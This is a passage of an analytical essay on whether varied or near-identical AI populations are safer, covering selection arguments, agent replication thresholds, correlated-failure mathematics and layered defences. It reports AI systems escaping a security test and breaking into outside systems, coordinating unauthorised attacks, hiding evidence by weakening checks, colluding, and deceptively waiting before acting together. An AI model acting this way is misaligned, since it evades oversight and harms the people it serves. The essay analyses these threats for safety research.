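The formula also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If each round is a yearly release of new models, 48 rounds take about half a century, which gives people plenty of time to notice, but if users swap and modify agents every day, they take about seven weeks. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually become much shorter than a day.

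Selection can spread a good trait just as easily. If the harmless variant had the 10% advantage, the same calculation would show the harmful one dying out, and a uniformly harmful population would have no better variant for selection to favour. Hendrycks agrees that being useful helps a system spread, but adds that merely seeming useful does too. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents played a cooperation game over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. The results depended on the model the agents were built on. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those of Google's Gemini were often below 60%.

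The main objection to Hendrycks is that people choose which AI systems to copy. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development with dog breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders chose not to breed from aggressive animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

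Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. A system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to an argument about evolution, but a system that was already selfish could still deceive its developers.

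The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went "feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates the case for domestication but describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. It presents this as a stronger reason for concern than the more common argument that an intelligent system will seek power and try to preserve itself because both help with almost any goal.

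The strength of Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on how much control people have over copying and whether they can see the traits they are selecting. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but a company comparing two sales agents by their sales figures may not see how each agent got them. A developer decides which models to release, but once a model's weights are public, thousands of strangers decide which altered versions to keep. Variety is also likely to grow fastest among these open-weight models, so the argument is stronger for them than for models that only their developers can copy.

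Hendrycks also lists benefits of variation. It makes a population more resilient, because one fault is less likely to affect every member, and he thinks several AIs with different goals may well be less dangerous than one very powerful system. But while a resilient AI population is good for people if the systems run hospitals, it is also harder to shut down if people are trying to do so.

### Population thresholds

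In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species this effect is so strong that small populations die out while larger ones grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue in *Ecology of AI Agents* that populations of misaligned AI agents could behave the same way.

Their model concerns agents that try to bring further agents into operation without permission. (They wrote it after an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems.) The population gains members when attempts succeed, and loses members when people shut agents down or the agents run out of resources. If each agent works alone, the population changes according to

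τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

N is the number of agents, and dN/dt is its rate of change. τ is the average length of an attempt, q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during each attempt. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. N affects how many agents are added and lost, but not whether the population grows or shrinks.

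If the agents work together, their chance of success depends on how many there are. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N):

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ], where p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the chance of success that testers measured in a group of size N_ref, and β describes how much the agents gain from collaborating. The formula comes from treating each attempt as a search through a branching set of possibilities, in which a larger group can explore more branches. Setting gains equal to losses gives the critical population size:

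N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the worked case, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to sustain itself. With β = 0.035, doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so the group reaches 20% only at a critical size of about 463 agents. The table uses κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, which give the required 20%.

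| Number of agents | Chance of success | Gained per attempt | Lost per attempt | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 5% | 10% | −5% |
| 463 | 0.20 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 14% | 10% | +4% |

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might conclude that the model was safe in this respect. The same model would be dangerous in a population of 10,000, although no agent had become more capable. In the any-failure calculation, a tester could work out the risk from a thousand systems by knowing the risk from one, but here the tester also has to know β.

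Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that developers increase the size of agent populations gradually, in controlled settings, and measure how success changes with size. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

The model rests on strong assumptions. A successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing population, so computing resources never become scarce. The fraction lost stays constant, although a larger population might be easier to detect and might provoke a stronger response. The agents also have to share their work efficiently. Crawley and Tanaka tried other versions of this last assumption, with these results:

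- If coordination wastes some of the effort of larger groups, the threshold can rise from 463 to 1,714.
- If a bottleneck limits the total useful work, the threshold is about 550 in their example, but it disappears when the gain from collaboration is too small, and then every population shrinks.
- If crowding makes very large groups less effective, populations grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

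The value of β is also very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. In the worked case, these values would put the threshold anywhere from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. The benchmark doesn't test whether a group can add members to itself. Crawley and Tanaka offer the fit only as a check that the formula is consistent with the data, and say that their model does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

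In the model, a population reaches the threshold by growing, not by becoming more varied. The agents may differ from one another, but the mix stays the same as the population grows, and a population of identical copies could have a threshold too. Variety might still raise or lower the threshold. Agents that reason differently might search in different places and gain more from working together. If that doubled β in the worked case, the threshold would fall from 463 to 86. Agents with clashing conventions, like the two drivers, might instead get in each other's way. If that halved β, the threshold would rise to about 13,400.

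## Why do others expect diversity to make AI safer?

People who favour a varied AI population mostly fear a different event from the one in the any-failure calculation. They can accept that some system will eventually go wrong, but they worry that nothing will be left to stop it. This may happen in a population of near-copies, because all the copies share the flaw that made one go wrong.

### Unlike systems rarely fail together

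The proposal that King's College London publicised comes from Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and conclude that people should manage misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it.

The proof relies on the mathematician Alan Turing's result that no single procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, a supplement to the paper, describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs a program in the background. If the program stops, the agent settles on one fixed answer. If it never stops, the agent's answers keep changing. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent would settle could also always tell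 whether the program would stop, which Turing showed is impossible.

They also argue from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They reason that an AI system as general as a person will meet questions it cannot settle by proof and have to guess, and that a second system built to control it will have the same weakness.

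Turing's result is solid, but it supports much less than this. It rules out a test that works on every possible agent, but not a proof about a particular agent, and programmers often prove that particular programs stop. Failing to settle is also different from doing harm, since an agent could settle on a harmful policy or alternate forever between harmless ones. And the proof gives no reason to prefer many systems to one, because a group of AI agents running on computers is itself a computation, and just as undecidable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that the same proof makes steering an AI "equally impossible", which is a problem for a proposal in which agents steer one another. But the case for variety doesn't need the theorem, only the assumption that developers sometimes fail.

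Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use "agentic neurodivergence" to mean deliberately giving agents different objectives, so that each reasons and acts on its own principle. One agent might maximise total welfare, another follow rules, another seek the truth and another look for novelty. The term doesn't cover random variation in output. The agents have no central coordinator, because it would be another agent that could go wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), they suggest that people should ally themselves with whichever agents are closest to human interests.

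Both the earlier version and the supplement claim that the probability of all the agents turning harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of n independent agents has a probability p of turning harmful, the probability that they all do is p^n. For ten agents with a probability of 0.1 each, that is one in 10 billion.

Under this claim, a population of ten agents counts as safe as long as one stays harmless, even if the other nine are attacking people. The claim doesn't cover the probability that at least one agent fails, which is 0.65 for the same ten agents.

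It also assumes that the agents are independent. If there were a 1% chance that a shared flaw made every agent harmful, the joint-failure probability could never fall below 1%, however many agents there were. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues try to secure independence by assuming "orthogonal objectives", which roughly means unrelated ones. But agents with unrelated objectives may have learned the same mistakes from the same data. Their different goals can also lead to the same harmful conduct. For example, an agent that plants forests and an agent that makes computer chips could both find it useful to seize land, money and computing power.

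### The debate experiments

To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had AI models debate ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech, universal basic income and the exploitation of the Earth. One group had proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the other had open-weight models. The proprietary group also included Meta's LLaMA, although Meta publishes its weights. Prompts gave the models roles, such as putting humans first, balancing ecology against the economy, or maximising efficiency. The models took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or a run of repetitive turns. The two groups produced 1,029 comments in total.

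Disruptors tried to change the other participants' minds. In the proprietary debates, the disruptor was a human expert in AI ethics who questioned whether human interests should come first. In the open-model debates, the disruptors were two models, Mistral-OpenOrca, which attacked human-centred values, and TinyLlama, which proposed extreme measures to protect the environment, such as government by AI.

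The main measure was an "opinion stability index", which the researchers calculated for each comment:

0.4 × (similarity in meaning to the recent discussion) + 0.3 × (steadiness of complexity) + 0.3 × (steadiness of tone).

The researchers counted a fall below a threshold as a change of opinion, and set that threshold separately for each topic, at between 0.3 and 0.7. They attributed the change to a disruptor if it came soon enough after the disruptor's comments and was close enough to them in meaning, or if the two agents' shifts were strongly correlated.

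| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptors | One human | Two AI models |
| Distinct clusters of meaning | About 5 at most | More than 12 |
| Change in meaning between consecutive comments (0 to 1) | Mostly below 0.4 | Up to 1.0 |
| Opinion changes credited to disruptors, per model and topic | 1 or 2, in a few cases | Up to 3 to 5, in many cases |

The tone stayed mostly positive in both the proprietary and open groups. The most easily influenced models were LLaMA among the proprietary models and openchat among the open ones. The researchers conclude that open models are more diverse and therefore form a more resilient population, less likely to converge on one harmful view.

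The comparison can't support that conclusion. The open models faced two disruptors and the proprietary models faced one, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give as a likely reason for the open models' greater variability. Also, one of the disruptors was a person and the others were language models. Finally, the open debates involved about a dozen models and the proprietary debates five or six, which could produce more clusters of meaning even without any difference in openness.

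The index is also only a rough guide to opinions. Suppose a comment scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.9 for complexity. Its index is 0.89 if its tone is perfectly steady. If the agent makes the same argument in a much gloomier tone, and the tone score drops to 0.3, the index falls to 0.68, which is below the highest threshold the researchers allowed. The test for attributing instability to a disruptor was loose as well. In a 50-comment debate, an unstable comment directly after a disruptor's counted as the disruptor's influence if the similarity between the two was at least about 0.4, and two comments on the same topic may well be that similar anyway. The researchers did their own check of the measures, on a sample of debates.

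Even with perfect measures, the debates would show that the open models were easier to sway, and the disruptors were trying to sway them towards harm. A population that two hostile agents can sway like this doesn't seem resilient. The researchers' answer, as King's College London describes it, is that the rigidity that made commercial models hard to push into harmful positions also made them harder to correct if they were already off course. That may be true, but the experiment tested only whether disruptors could push models towards harm. A direct test would start with a misaligned model and see whether other models could correct it.

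Prompted debates are also weak evidence of how models would act. A model that argues for government by AI because a prompt told it to has shown that it can play the part. The reported results measure only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether a model would help set up such a government if it had the tools. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think the main danger from AI is misuse by people. If so, models that are easy to influence could add to that danger, because the people influencing them may be the ones who would misuse them.

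### Warnings and second chances

Near-copies may also give people less warning. Some of the researchers who expect advanced AI systems to resemble one another closely also expect them to be about equally well aligned, so that either nearly all of them are safe or nearly none are. Besides the cost of training and the imitation of whatever worked, they point to other pressures:

- Most organisations will rent the leading model instead of building their own.
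- Developers will use each generation of AI to help build the next, which will tend to preserve whatever aims the earlier one had.
- Risk-takers with unusual methods will arrive later, when the leaders are too far ahead for it to matter much.

Military aircraft are a partial precedent. The rival fighters of the Second World War were all metal monoplanes, and they resembled one another far more than they resembled the fighters of the previous war. But the Manhattan Project developed two very different atomic bombs, both of which worked, because nobody was sure beforehand which one would.

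If the researchers are right, good and bad AI systems will seldom exist side by side, so people with good systems won't often have to fight bad ones. Similar systems should also find it easy to cooperate, which makes wars and failed bargains between AIs less likely. This point favours similarity, though the researchers worry about it for other reasons. The alignment of the first advanced system becomes critical, because later ones will resemble it. And people may get no warning of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training and testing so that it can pursue other aims later.

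A deceptive system has a reason to wait until it is likely to succeed. Among near-copies, it risks little by waiting, because a system that replaces it or acts first will probably have similar aims. All the copies can hold back and then act together, and people may not recover from the result. In a mixed population, a deceptive system that waits might lose its chance to achieve its aims, because a rival with different aims could seize power or a successor could replace it. So it may act early, fail, and alert everyone. Another system might also expose it.

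In Sotala's scenario, the same fear of a rival is a reason to expect more attempts. In this argument, those attempts are valuable if they fail and people learn from them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten systems each have a 10% chance of being deceptive. If they are copies, there is a 10% chance that all of them are deceptive. If their joint attempt would succeed 60% of the time, the risk of disaster is 10% × 60% = 6%. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one is deceptive is 65%. Suppose a lone, early attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and a failed attempt leads people to find and fix any other deceptive systems. The risk is then 65% × 10% = 6.5%, almost the same as for the copies. If people ignore the warnings and every deceptive system makes an attempt, each with a 10% chance of success, the risk rises to 9.6%. In this example, diversity's extra danger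 is roughly canceled only if people act on the warnings.

Critics of the no-warning argument doubt that similarity would prevent warnings. A deceptive system might be too incompetent to hide its aims, or researchers might catch it in a laboratory, and neither requires a rival AI. They think similarity mainly removes the chance that one AI will expose another. Defenders reply that a system can learn to wait before it is able to win, just as a crew planning a mutiny would not alert the captain with a trial run. Keeping quiet, they argue, takes no sudden leap in ability. The two sides also mean different things by a warning. Some count a worrying laboratory result if it persuades experts. Others think only deaths or heavy losses will persuade governments and companies to change course, and such losses are less likely if the systems wait.

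One developer's technology has already produced a serious warning, so warnings don't always require variety. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the agent was still trying to solve the test OpenAI had set and wasn't hiding any aims of its own, so the episode is weak evidence about whether deceptive systems would wait.

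### Systems that check one another

In a varied population, some AI systems might also help restrain others. The engineer Eric Drexler has imagined people using AI services to hold a hostile AI in check, and the science-fiction writer David Brin has argued that rival AIs could hold one another accountable. Supporters of spreading AI widely argue that the more people have capable AI, the harder it is for any one system to overpower the rest.

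DeBardeleben wants checks for a more practical reason, which is that an AI agent has no personal stake at the moment it acts. A scientist who falsifies a result knows beforehand that they risk losing their career, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Its developer can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, and a court can punish the company, but neither gives it that stake. He therefore proposes "engineered heterogeneity", under which the process that proposes an action must not be the only one to approve and audit it.

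In his example, an agent has to fix a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the run finish by loosening the tolerance for numerical error or by removing the diagnostic that revealed the problem. Either change would complete the task and hide evidence that the physics was wrong. A separate reviewer could reject it.

The reviewer helps more when its mistakes differ from the agent's. If the agent proposes a harmful change once in 100 tasks and an independent reviewer misses one in ten harmful changes, one gets through every 1,000 tasks on average. If the reviewer is a copy that overlooks exactly what the agent overlooks, one still gets through every 100 tasks.

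The reviewer might also see the problem and keep quiet. Cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the people they serve is called collusion, and variety should make it harder. Suppose a plot stays secret only if five systems all keep quiet, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. The plot stays secret 20% of the time if the systems are copies that always decide alike, but only about once in 3,000 times if they decide independently. A system that tries to recruit an unfamiliar partner also has to reveal the plot, and the partner may report it.

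But whatever makes collusion difficult can make honest cooperation difficult too. The different ideas of fairness that would have made it hard for the two systems to conspire also made them poor negotiators. People may therefore prefer varied AIs for watching one another but similar ones for settling disputes between states.

The most serious objection to mutual checking is that a defender may not have time to stop an attack before the damage is done. A hostile system could copy itself until it controlled most of the available computing power. If it doubled its resources every day and an equally able defender began ten days later, doubling at the same rate, the attacker would be about 1,000 times the defender's size. If doubling took a month, the same head start would make the attacker only about 26% larger. People who expect AI systems to keep each other in check are therefore assuming that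 no system can far outgrow the others before they notice and respond.

Human approval slows defenders down further. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the OpenAI agent had taken over several days. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 290 hours, or 12 days without sleep. Reviewing such an agent action by action will therefore probably require AI reviewers, and it matters whether they share the agent's flaws.

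Checking works best where an action has to wait for approval. A laboratory can refuse to run any job that a second system hasn't approved, and it can give the proposing agent no other way to submit jobs. The agent's speed then gives it no advantage. In an open population, a hostile system can act without approval, and the others can only react. The ecosystem that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose is open in this way, because it has no central authority to make systems wait. Spreading AI widely has the same weakness, and it also increases the number of systems that could start an attack.

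### Is monoculture dangerous in itself?

Many critics object to monoculture whether or not any system is misaligned. They often compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) assess these objections for cases where one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type, focusing on hiring. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

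The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that if every firm uses it, a person rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that once one firm's top candidate has taken a job, the runner-up can be the next firm's first choice. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. In their example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate ends up jobless in two of them. With separate algorithms there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is jobless in 12, so the chance is one third in both cases.

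A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole social group by ranking all of its members last, and one algorithm is more likely to have that bias than 90 algorithms are to share it. But even someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has one vacancy and a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan find that monoculture is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If none is, they find that separate algorithms can still leave a whole group jobless by bad luck, while a shared one can't. They add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when a single algorithm produces all the decisions.

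They are also unconvinced by worries about people's control over their own prospects. With a single algorithm, applicants have one target to game, but with many algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and game its algorithm.

The objections about information are stronger. Different algorithms make different mistakes, so together they contain more information than any one of them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate with error. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, because every decision then used all the information. This is still a monoculture, since every firm uses the same average, so improving a bad monoculture may work better than replacing it with separate algorithms. It is less clear that anybody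 would pay to build the average, since somebody has to collect all the separate information first. Hedden and Raghavan also note that real algorithms make correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of having many, and that a firm can profit from finding something its rivals overlook.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it leads to too little exploration. Suppose people choose one after another between two options, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has bad luck early on and everybody sees the same results, everybody may abandon it and never discover the mistake. If people belong to separate groups that see only their own results, one group may stay with the better option long enough to learn that it is better. In simulations of 1,000 choices, populations split into more groups failed less often to identify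 the better option. A shared algorithm could be designed to experiment, but then some users would have to accept a worse choice so that others could benefit later.

Some of these results apply to catastrophes better than others. The reply about exclusion assumes a fixed number of jobs, so that one candidate's loss is another's gain, but the number of disasters is not fixed. If a shared flaw disables the AI systems in every hospital on the same day, no hospital gains, and patients have nowhere to go. Hedden and Raghavan consider a closer parallel, in which firms hire everyone above a set score. The number of jobs can then vary, and more people find one under separate algorithms than under a shared one.

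Averaging is also less reassuring when the danger is catastrophe. It reduces ordinary errors, but anyone who corrupts the combined system also corrupts every decision that depends on it. The same worry led Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues to reject a central coordinator.

The objection about exploration applies more directly. If every developer uses whichever safety method looks best so far, a better method that did poorly in an early trial may never be tried again. Variety among developers would make a second trial more likely. But a developer who tries an unproven safety method on a very capable system may put everyone at risk, whereas a recruiter who hires an unproven candidate risks one bad hire.

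## Can both arguments be right at once?

Both arguments can be right about the same population. When AI systems fail together less often, it is more likely that at least one of them fails and less likely that all of them do.

If ten AI systems each have a 0.1 chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.1 = 1 a year, regardless of how the failures are related. If the systems are copies that always fail together, all ten fail in about one year out of ten, and none fail in the other nine. If they fail independently, as in the earlier examples, the probability that at least one fails in a given year is 0.65, and the probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion.

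A population can also lie between these extremes. The correlation between failures is 0 if the systems fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard model for the cases in between, and in it each failure makes the next one more likely. For example, let each of ten systems have a 0.1 chance of failing, with a correlation of 0.5. If the first system fails, the second system's chance rises to 0.55. If both fail, the third system's chance is 0.70, and so on up to 0.91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten chances gives a 0.013 probability that all ten fail.

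If the first system works instead, the second system's chance of failing drops to 0.05, and it keeps dropping with each further success. The chance that all ten systems work is 0.74, so the chance of at least one failure is 0.26.

As the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the probability that at least one system fails rises from 0.10 to 0.26 to 0.65, and the probability that they all fail drops from 0.10 to 0.013 to one in 10 billion. Each system's own probability of failure stays the same. Someone worried about a single rogue system should therefore prefer the copies, while independent systems are the better choice for avoiding a failure of every system at once.

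### Why one change has both effects

Suppose each year has its own failure rate, Q, which applies to all N systems. Q might be high in a year when somebody discovers a new way to get past safeguards. Given that year's rate, the systems fail independently. The average of Q over many years is p, so each system's overall chance of failing is still p.

In a year with rate Q, the chance that no system fails is (1 − Q)^N, and the chance that all of them fail is Q^N. The overall chances are the averages of these over all years, which mathematicians write with an E:

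- P(none fails) = E[(1 − Q)^N];
- P(all fail) = E[Q^N].

Both expressions are convex, meaning that their graphs bend upwards, for Q between 0 and 1 and N of at least 2. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. Therefore

- E[(1 − Q)^N] ≥ (1 − p)^N, so at least one failure is no more likely than it would be under independence;
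- E[Q^N] ≥ p^N, so total failure is no less likely than it would be under independence.

For example, suppose the failure rate is 0 in half of all years and 0.2 in the other half, which averages 0.1. The good years have no failures, and about 11% of the bad years have none either. The probability of at least one failure in a year is therefore 0.45, compared with 0.65 for independent systems. The probability that all ten systems fail is 0.5 × 0.2^10, or about 5 in 100 million, which is 512 times the figure for independent systems.

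Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used this kind of model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their rate varies between inputs instead of years, and is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They proved that the programs fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications. For two programs, the chance that both fail is p² plus the variance of the rate, where p is the average rate.

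They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin influences the other. Two AI developers could likewise work in isolation and still produce systems that fail together, because some problems are hard for everybody.

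In *STK3405*, their University of Oslo lecture notes, Huseby and Dahl prove the same two results for a broader class of positively related failures, including cases where the systems have different chances of failing. An engineer who wrongly assumes that parts fail independently will underestimate the reliability of a machine that needs every part to work, and overestimate the reliability of a machine that needs only one. For machines in between, Huseby and Dahl conclude that the error could go either way.

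Failures can also be negatively related, so that one system's failure makes another's less likely. If ten specialist systems each failed one year in ten, and no two ever failed in the same year, exactly one would fail every year. Designing systems to cover one another's weaknesses can therefore make at least one failure more likely, and simultaneous failures less likely, than if the systems failed independently.

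### How many systems have to fail?

Many harms need more than one failure but fewer than ten. The harm threshold is the number of systems that must fail together before the harm occurs. The table gives the chance of reaching various thresholds with the same ten systems.

| Failures needed | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
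| 3 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10^-10 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

Independent systems are more dangerous than copies if two failures are enough to cause the harm, but less dangerous if it takes three. Neither can be safer at every threshold, because the chances of reaching each of the ten thresholds add up to the expected number of failures, which is 1 in every column. A year with three failures, for example, reaches the thresholds of one, two and three, so it counts three times in the sum. Changing the correlation moves risk from some thresholds to others, and the total falls only if the systems become less likely to fail.

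At a threshold of three, the middle column is the worst. A modest increase in variety among near-copies could therefore raise the risk of such a harm, even though full independence would lower it.

The same pattern appears in finance, where investors can buy cover that pays out when the first, second or third borrower in a group defaults. Hull and White (2004), in *Valuation of a CDO and an nth to Default CDS*, calculated fair prices for such cover on a group of ten borrowers, each with about a 1% chance of defaulting each year. The table gives the annual price as a percentage of the insured amount.

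| Cover pays out on | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First default | 6.03 | 4.40 | 2.93 |
| Second default | 0.98 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Third default | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

As the correlation rises, first-default cover gets cheaper and third-default cover gets more expensive. Second-default cover gets more expensive and then slightly cheaper, the same pattern as the risk from the AI systems at a threshold of three. These prices come from a model, so they illustrate the mathematics but are not separate evidence for it.

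The threshold at which independent systems become safer than copies also depends on how many systems there are and how often they fail. With 100 systems that each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independent systems are more dangerous than copies at every threshold up to 14. With ten systems that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, independent systems are much safer at a threshold of two, with a risk of about 1 in 22,000, against 1 in 1,000 for copies. Variety therefore looks best when failures are rare and a single failure does little damage.

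The chance that all ten systems fail depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Suppose that in half of all years the ten systems behave as perfect copies, and in the other half they fail independently. The correlation between any two is again 0.5, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.05, nearly four times the beta-binomial figure. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could describe how programs fail together. Researchers who measure how often pairs of AI systems make the same mistake will also need to know how often large groups do.

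### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished situations that depend on the smallest contribution from those that depend on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the distinction to computer security and illustrates it with city walls. If a city has one wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the wall's lowest point, which is the weakest-link case. If the city has several walls, one behind another, its safety depends on the highest wall, which is the best-shot case. In a third case, safety depends on everyone's total effort.

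Harms from AI can be sorted in the same way:

| Harm | What has to happen | Effect of less correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system releases a pathogen | One system fails (weakest link) | More likely |
| AI traders crash a market by selling at once | Several systems fail together | Depends on how many |
| A dangerous order gets past every reviewer | All the safeguards fail (best shot) | Less likely |

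The people who deploy the systems can sometimes raise the threshold by requiring several systems to support an action, but this reduces the risk only if the systems differ. Suppose that any of the ten systems can order dangerous materials from a laboratory, and that a system fails if it is willing to place or support a harmful order. If the laboratory starts to require the support of three systems, the yearly risk from independent systems falls from 0.65 to 0.07. The risk from copies stays at 0.10, because whenever one copy would place the order, the others would support it.

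Varian also shows that having several possible protectors can tempt each to do less. In his model of the best-shot case, only the person with the most to gain relative to the cost makes any effort, and the others rely on that person. Three companies that could each screen orders for dangerous materials might likewise leave the work to whichever has the most to lose, so that only one safeguard operates even though an outsider would count three.

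### Varied attackers against varied defences

Real attacks often combine the weakest-link and best-shot cases. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past every defence, but a single success among many attempts may be enough for disaster. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for this in cybersecurity. Let p now be the chance that a given defence fails against a given attempt. If there are n independent defences, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. If there are N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

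L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

With p = 0.1 and N = 1,000, three defences give L = 0.63, four give 0.10 and five give 0.01. Each added defence offsets a tenfold increase in the number of attempts. Weak defences can also work if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by five attackers at about 1 in 1,000.

The formula assumes that both the attacks and the defences are varied. Lohn points out that today's large automated attacks mostly repeat the same technique, so a target's defences that stop one attempt usually stop them all. AI could make each attempt different. The table shows the chance of a breach with three defences and 1,000 attempts.

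| | Identical attempts | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Defences that always fail together | 0.10 | Almost 1 |
| Independent defences | 0.001 | 0.63 |

Defenders do best when their own systems vary and the attackers' do not. But a more varied AI population may well bring variety to both sides. With three defences, that raises the risk of a breach from 0.10 (top left) to 0.63 (bottom right). With four, the risk is about the same as in the uniform population, and with five it is ten times lower. If attackers make a million attempts, it takes seven defences to match the uniform population's risk. So if both sides vary, the effect on risk depends on whether people build enough defences for the number of attempts. Lohn notes that extra defences can cost money, slow down work and annoy users.

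If the average stays the same, unequal chances of success among attackers also make at least one success more likely, while unequal chances of failure among defences make it less likely that all of them fail. Two independent defences that each fail 10% of the time let through 1% of attempts. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 19%, the average is the same, but only 0.19% of attempts get through.

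A shared flaw can undo most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness shared by all the defences, which are otherwise independent. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × p^n. Over 1,000 attempts, adding a fourth defence reduces the chance of a breach from 0.86 to 0.67, whereas without the flaw the reduction would be from 0.63 to 0.10. Further defences can't bring the chance below 0.63, because that is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 attempts exploits the shared weakness.

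Eckhardt and Lee found a similar limit for programs that decide by majority vote. In one of their hypothetical examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is less than one failure in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but because their failures overlap, seventeen are needed. In another example, at least half of all the programs that programmers might write fail on certain inputs. Adding programs doesn't help with those inputs, so the failure rate never falls below 5 in a million.

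It therefore matters how much the safeguards on AI systems overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven AI safety techniques across seven conditions under which they might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training share nearly all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, an AI system rates them; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

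Dung and Mai see more promise in combining AI debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system but would fail if the two colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but it might fail if a model became deceptive early in training. The main weakness the two techniques share, which six of the seven techniques have, is that a model might behave well in training and dangerously in new situations.

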